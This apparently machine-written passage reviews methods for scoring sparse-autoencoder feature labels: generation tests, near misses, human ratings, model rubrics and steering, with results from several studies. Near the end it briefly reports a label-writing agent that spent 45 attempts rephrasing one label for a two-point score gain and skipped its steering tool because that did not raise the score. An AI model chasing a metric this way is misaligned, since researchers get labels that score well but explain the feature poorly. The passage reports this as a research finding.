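A label can get a perfect generation score even if it leaves out most of what activates the feature, because the writer never produces text that the label doesn't cover. In the table, "don't stop" and "can't stop" are equally common, and the writer uses one of them in three out of ten passages about "stop".

| Label | Generation score | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
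| "stop" | 0.3 | 1 | 0.46 |
| "don't stop" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| "don't stop" or "can't stop" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Generation scoring correctly marks down the first label, but it can't separate the second from the third. A label for "don't stop" in song lyrics would also score 1, even though its recall would be lower still.

Oikarinen and colleagues explain why a better formula doesn't solve the problem. When a tester compares written passages with a corpus, the written passages count as fitting the label and all corpus texts count as not fitting, even though some do. The list of fitting texts is therefore incomplete, and a formula sensitive to the missing texts would give a good label too low a score. Most studies that use written passages therefore choose formulas that are barely sensitive to missing texts, but those formulas fail the Missing Labels Test and favour labels that are too narrow.

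A threshold on activation strength adds to the bias toward narrow labels. For the feature that responds most strongly to nuclear weapons, a label that also covered other international conflict would lead to some passages that activate the feature only weakly. The test by He and colleagues would count those passages as failures, so "nuclear weapons" would score higher even if the wider label were accurate.

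Training on activations can push the explainer towards narrow labels. He et al. tested two, six and ten candidate labels per feature. With more candidates, the success rate on written sentences rose, but the labels described the feature's effect on the model's output less accurately. They suggest that choosing the label with the strongest activation narrows its meaning.

Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining precision from written text with recall from existing text, as Huang and colleagues did. The F1 column shows the effect. People could judge recall from passages that activate the feature, or a model could check whether the label fits each text in the test, including those from the corpus. The combined score still depends on which passages the writer chooses. If the writer used "don't stop" in all ten passages, the label "stop" would have an F1 of 1.

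### Writing near misses

Text just outside a label could reveal that the label is too narrow. For example, if a feature labeled "don't stop" also activated on "can't stop", the label would be leaving something out. But EleutherAI warned in 2024 that models were poor at writing text that almost contains a concept or that negates it. Puri and colleagues draw their negatives from natural text for a similar reason, comparing the problem to asking a model not to think about pink elephants. In the lenient test by He and colleagues, the writer produces negatives unrelated to the label, which are easier to write but provide little information about where the feature stops being active.

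Newer models can write at least some useful near misses. For a feature that responds to locks in program code, which stop parallel processes from interfering with each other, *SAGE* tested the sentence "He turned the lock on the door." The feature's activation stayed at its baseline, so the final label excludes everyday uses of "lock".

Measuring the activation shows whether a passage activates the feature, but not whether it fits the label. If a supposed near miss fits the label, the tester will draw the wrong conclusion from it. Likewise, the paraphrases in the reasoning study count against the label only if Gemini preserved the reasoning. Anthropic's contrastive evaluation depends on its writer in the same way. A second model could check the passages, but its mistakes would affect the result, as a scorer's mistakes do in detection.

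## What human raters and quality rubrics add

People can judge a feature label in three ways. They can say whether it fits a passage on which the feature is active, use it to predict which new passages will activate the feature, or try using it for a task, such as changing how the model writes. Researchers have offered all three as evidence for labels or for automatic scores, but a label that is far too broad can pass some of these tests even when the rater makes no mistake.

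Suppose a rater reads 50 captions that activate the scale-bar feature and decides whether "text about science" fits each one. The rater should say yes every time. As Oikarinen and colleagues noted, this kind of inspection measures only recall, so even a careful rater will be as lenient as an automated scorer. Using the label to predict the feature's activations on new passages can show that it is too broad, but only if some of those passages contain science but no scale bars. A task can show this only if success depends on distinguishing scale bars from science in general.

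### Ratings on activating passages

Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels on 700 passages, or between eight and nine passages per label. For each passage, the rater chose one of four grades:

1. The label is not related to the text.
2. The label is "vaguely related" to the text.
3. The label is incomplete but present in the text.
4. The label describes the activation of the tokens.

A label's human score was its average grade over at least five passages. The table shows how well the ranking of labels by human score matched their ranking by each of five automatic scores. Surprisal measures how much more a label helps a language model predict the text of activating passages than that of inactive ones.

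| Automatic score | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

The top grade makes sense only where there are active tokens to describe, so the ratings amount to a graded form of recall. The label "stop" could get a 4 on every "don't stop" and "can't stop" passage, and it also passes fuzzing with random negatives. The human ratings and the fuzzing score would then agree because neither method detected that the label is too broad. The correlation of 0.69 supports using fuzzing in place of this kind of human rating, but it isn't evidence that either method detects broad labels.

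Raters can use the middle grades to mark down some broad or vague labels. Someone who sees the words "scale bar" marked in a caption might call "text about science" incomplete. Someone who can't tell whether "words that add context" covers a marked word might choose "vaguely related". But that grade describes how closely the label relates to the passage, not how clear the label is. A clear label about court cases could get the same grade on a passage about police work, so a low average doesn't show that a label is vague.

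The order of the top three scores is also uncertain. With only 81 labels, chance could explain the gap between fuzzing and detection.

### People who repeat the scorer's task

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, tested prediction. They propose a way of training SAEs that reduces feature splitting and absorption, and they used GPT-5-mini to score the resulting labels. To check this scorer, they recruited three people from a university and gave them 30 features from SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, an annotator went through the whole procedure:

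1. Read the same activating passages as the explainer, with the active words highlighted.
2. Write a label of at most 30 words.
3. Read 15 new passages and mark the ones that should activate the feature.

Each person made 450 predictions, of which 96.7 to 97.8 percent matched GPT-5-mini's (97.3 percent on average). If a person and a model each picked a third of the passages at random, they would agree on only 56 percent of them. Feature scores from people and from the model had an average correlation of 0.74.

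The annotators worked from their own labels, so the study didn't test whether people could use the model's labels. It found that people and models who read the same examples made nearly the same predictions. That is a good reason to use GPT-5-mini in place of people on this task, but the predictions could match even if neither label were precise or useful.

The sample test that Jin and colleagues print shows that the task can require little precision. The label is "words for round or circular shapes". Nine of the 15 passages contain no such words and cover subjects including Facebook, share trading and American football. Five use "circular" or "round" to describe a shape. The remaining passage mentions the "eleventh round" of a racing series and is the only one that careful readers are likely to disagree about. A much broader label, "words describing shapes", would lead to the same answers,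 because none of the passages mentions a square or a triangle.

The instructions also encouraged a loose reading by telling both the annotators and the model to avoid being "overly specific" when they interpreted a label. At the labelling stage, the instructions warned against labels that were too broad or too specific, but included no passages where the feature was inactive.

A high match rate doesn't imply high accuracy either. In the main evaluation, GPT-5-mini's predictions were right about 92 percent of the time. If the same was true for these 30 features, it was wrong on about 8 percent of the passages, and a person who disagreed with it on only 2.7 percent avoided at most about a third of those errors and made the rest too.

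### Features that psychologists rejected

Experts and a model agreed much less in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026), which looked for features that control personality traits in an open model with eight billion parameters. The study started from pairs of sentences that describe the same situation but opposite reactions, such as an outgoing one and a reserved one. It kept the features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction than for the other.

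The next step was steering, which adds a feature's direction to the model's activations while it generates text. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a large language model, evaluated whether replies generated at several steering strengths were coherent and whether they moved along the intended trait as the strength changed. Three psychologists judged the same 723 candidates independently, then discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus.

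| | Psychologists kept | Psychologists rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model kept** | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| **Model rejected** | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| **Total** | 138 | 585 | 723 |

Zhang and colleagues report an overlap of 75 percent, which is the model's recall: it kept 103 of the 138 features that the psychologists kept. The model kept 286 features in total, so its precision was only 36 percent.

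The model and the panel gave the same verdict on 70 percent of the candidates, but most of that agreement comes from features that both rejected. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 56 percent, so kappa is about 0.31. Before their discussion, the three psychologists had an average multi-rater kappa of 0.74. The task was therefore clear enough for experts to agree on, and the model was considerably more lenient than they were. Zhang and colleagues concluded that people should stay involved. In their final procedure, a psychologist checks the model's choices and a panel of three settles the uncertain cases.

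The panel judged validity, which covers more than breadth. A feature passed if steering with it moved the replies along the trait. Steering with one extraversion feature changed a reply from "kind and respectful" to full of energy and enthusiasm. "Extraversion" may be too broad a label for a feature that mainly produces enthusiastic language, but the panel didn't have to decide that, so the 183 features it rejected aren't a count of overly broad labels.

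### An audit of fifty labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne, who worked together in a research programme called SPAR in autumn 2025, looked for faults in the labels themselves. They took the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B and labelled them with Delphi, EleutherAI's software, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer. They also wrote a label of their own for each feature. A good label had to meet five criteria:

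- It accounts for most of the feature's activations.
- It takes one or two short sentences.
- It allows for edge cases and weaker activations.
- It has clear boundaries.
- It mentions any clear effect on the model's output.

Nineteen of the 50 automatic labels, or 38 percent, failed at least one criterion.

| Fault | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes the input when the feature is mainly about the output | 7 |
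| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too wordy | 3 |

The audit doesn't count broad and narrow labels separately, so at most seven of the 50 labels were in the table's first row for being too broad. The categories also overlap. One of the two "factually wrong" labels was "short substrings", for a feature that is active on tokens ending in "u". If most of those tokens are short, the label is true of them but far too broad. One wordy label listed days of the week and time ranges in 89 words. The auditors would have written "temporal information in formal event announcements".

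Because the audit covered only 50 features, the true failure rate for this SAE could plausibly be from 26 to 52 percent. The rate also depends on how strictly an auditor applies the criteria. Still, the audit could find faults that ratings on activating passages can't, because the criteria require a label to have clear boundaries and to hold up when someone tries to disprove it.

Parkhamchuk and Payne then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score labels from humans and from Delphi. Interpretability researchers wrote the human labels for 27 features with the help of Neuronpedia. They could write test sentences and steer the model as well as read examples.

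| Labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The experts' labels scored best on only one of the 27 features. Parkhamchuk and Payne still consider them better labels, and attribute the result to the scorer's poor handling of careful qualifications.

One of their examples supports this. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 percent on detection, while the human label, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59 percent. If the test had equal numbers of active and inactive passages, Delphi's label fit at least 95 percent of the active ones. The human label covers everything that Delphi's does, so it should fit at least as many. To score only 59 percent, it would also have to fit more than three-quarters of the inactive passages. Very few passages contain "thus far" or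 "to date", so the scorer must have misapplied the human label.

In another example, the experts' label about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways scored 30.5 percent on detection, well below chance, although the feature's behaviour matched it in manual tests. Its writer had seen the examples and knew which uses counted as nonstandard, but someone who has only the label has to guess. If other people would also guess wrongly, the label is vague and deserves a low score.

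Paulo and colleagues found that human labels scored about the same as those from Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so labels written by people aren't always hard for scorers to use. The experts in the later study may have done worse because they tried to cover weak activations and effects on the output, which adds conditions to a label.

### Rubrics that ask a model about quality

A rubric is a set of written grades for a judge to apply. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus compare labels with the text that activated each feature, using four grades:

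| Grade | Relation between the label and the activating text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout the passage |
| 1 | Related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text |
| 2 | Loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the words near it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the activating text |

Templeton and colleagues call this measure specificity. It rewards recall, so a broader label can easily get a higher grade. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature is most active on references to the bridge and weakly active on similar bridges and other monuments. "The Golden Gate Bridge" loses marks on those weak activations, while "bridges and monuments" would lose fewer. The narrower label would get the higher grade only if the judge took "cleanly identifies" to require an exact fit. As the only human check, Templeton and colleagues looked through a number of the ratings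 by hand, and they report no agreement rate.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) examine breadth more directly in *SAEVerbalizer*, where they train a language model to describe a feature from its direction alone. They needed good labels for training, so they first inspected 200 random features of a Gemma 3 SAE with about 262,000 features. For 155 of them, the strongest examples had no clear common pattern. Of the other 45, Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 (11.5 percent of the sample) and inaccurate for 22.

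That is far below the 62 percent of labels that passed the audit of Gemma-2-2B. The SAE in the audit had only about 16,000 features, and the labels came from a different explainer. Meng and colleagues also rejected features without a clear pattern before considering the labels, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

To filter labels on a large scale, they had a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters read each label beside up to 12 of the feature's strongest passages. It recorded which passages the label fitted, graded from 1 to 5 how consistent the passages were with each other, and graded the label's specificity:

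| Grade | Specificity of the label |
|---|---|
| 5 | Precise and nearly complete |
| 4 | Clear, with minor overbreadth |
| 3 | Useful but moderately broad |
| 2 | A vague umbrella label |
| 1 | An unrelated list, or too broad to use |

The prompt caps labels such as "sentence endings" and "words with subsequent context" at a score of 2 unless they name a more concrete role that the marked words share. The judge also must not count a passage as a match if the label would fit almost any word. To enter the training set, a label had to pass a looser round, then score at least 4 for both consistency and specificity in a stricter one. It also had to fit at least seven of eight passages.

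A judge using this rubric can catch some broad labels without seeing any negative examples. If all 12 passages are captions that mention a scale bar, the judge can see that "text about science" leaves out something the passages share. But the judge can't tell whether that detail matters to the feature or appears only in its strongest examples. For the feature that is most active on nuclear weapons, the judge would probably prefer "nuclear weapons" even if "international conflict" were more accurate.

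Grading the wording can also give an accurate label a low score. If a feature is active at the end of every sentence, "sentence endings" is exactly right, but the rubric scores it no higher than 2. Vagueness is a better reason than breadth to lower a score, because a phrase like "important words" is unclear whatever the feature does.

Meng and colleagues also checked 50 of the labels that passed the filter and found the passages generally coherent and the labels consistent with them. This is some evidence that the filter removes bad labels, but they again checked the labels against activating passages. They didn't compare the specificity grades with human grades, so we don't know whether people would draw the line between "moderately broad" and "minor overbreadth" in the same place.

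Their final evaluation no longer considers breadth. It compares each new label with Neuronpedia's and counts a match if either is a subset of the other. For one feature, whose strongest activation is always on the word "forever", Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the trained model's is "forever". The narrower label looks better, but the measure would also count a match if the two labels were swapped.

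### Usefulness for a task

Steering is the task that researchers have most often compared with label scores. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE got SAEBench's interpretability score, which comes from detection, and a steering score. For steering, they sampled 100 concepts per SAE from its labelled features and strengthened the matching feature while the model answered ordinary instructions. A judge graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read fluently (F):

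steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Because this is a harmonic mean, an answer that fails on any of the three gets zero.

Kendall's tau between the SAEs' interpretability scores and their usefulness for steering was 0.298. Tau is the share of pairs ranked in the same order on both measures minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Leaving ties aside, the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, where tau was 0.54, but that figure is based on only 15 SAEs.

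Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. Average steering scores rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, depending on the language model. The percentage improvement had almost no relation to interpretability, with a tau of −0.069. They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively. But a large percentage gain is easier from a low starting score, so this correlation doesn't show how an SAE's interpretability relates to its final score.

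The study compares averages for whole SAEs, so it provides little evidence about individual labels. A low steering score may mean that the features have little effect on the model, however good their labels are. A steering test may also give broad labels an advantage, because the feature's direction produces the same text whatever its label, and only the grade for expressing the concept depends on the label's wording. If strengthening the scale-bar feature made the model write about microscopes, the text would clearly express "science" but might never mention a scale bar.

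Some features predict a concept well but are of little use for steering. Zhang and colleagues describe a conscientiousness feature that was active on 88 percent of the sentences for one end of the trait and 10 percent of those for the other, but steering with it hardly changed the replies. Their extraversion feature separated its sentences less well, at 93 and 26 percent, yet steering with it had a strong effect.

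The opposite also happens. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words associated with reputation but whose label scored only 0.6 on detection. For features like this, they write labels from the effects of steering and score them by how much more likely the label seems to a language model after it reads steered text:

intervention score = average log p(label | steered text) − average log p(label | ordinary text)

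A label that fits any text should be about equally likely with or without the intervention, so its intervention score should be close to zero. In one layer, features with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. The fuzzing scores came from labels written from examples, so this suggests that some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them.

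Other tasks require less precise labels. *Less is Enough* (2026) has GPT-4o-mini rate how relevant each feature is to a task and drops those rated below "Maybe". The label "text about science" would be enough to keep the scale-bar feature for a task about scientific writing, but someone working on a task about microscope images might miss it among thousands of features with similar labels.

### Judging by prediction or by use

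The case for judging labels by prediction alone is that predictions can be checked against a record of when the feature was active, whatever the rater thinks of the label. A test should identify labels that sound convincing but predict badly, and people are as likely as a model to find such labels convincing. Prediction tests also work for millions of features, and testers can reduce their known leniency towards broad labels by using near-miss negatives and formulas that count precision. The result of a test based on use depends on the label's quality, but also on the feature's effect on the model and the difficulty of the task.

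People who favor judging labels by their use can reply that predictive scores also reward things no reader wants. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that could test its own labels. It spent 45 attempts rephrasing one label for a gain of two percentage points, without investigating the feature further. It rarely used its steering tool, since describing a feature's effects didn't raise the score. How broad a label should be also depends on the reader's purpose. Someone who raises an alarm whenever a "deception" feature is active needs precision more than someone who is only searching.

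This disagreement is partly about scorers and partly about which passages belong in the test. If a stronger scorer gave the longer "so far" label the score it deserves, careful wording would no longer lower the prediction score in that case. A test for the person raising alarms could take its negatives from the conversations that the alarm will monitor, in their natural proportions, so that precision on the test would estimate how often an alarm is right. None of the studies described here tested usefulness more directly by giving people different labels for the same feature and comparing how well they did the same task.
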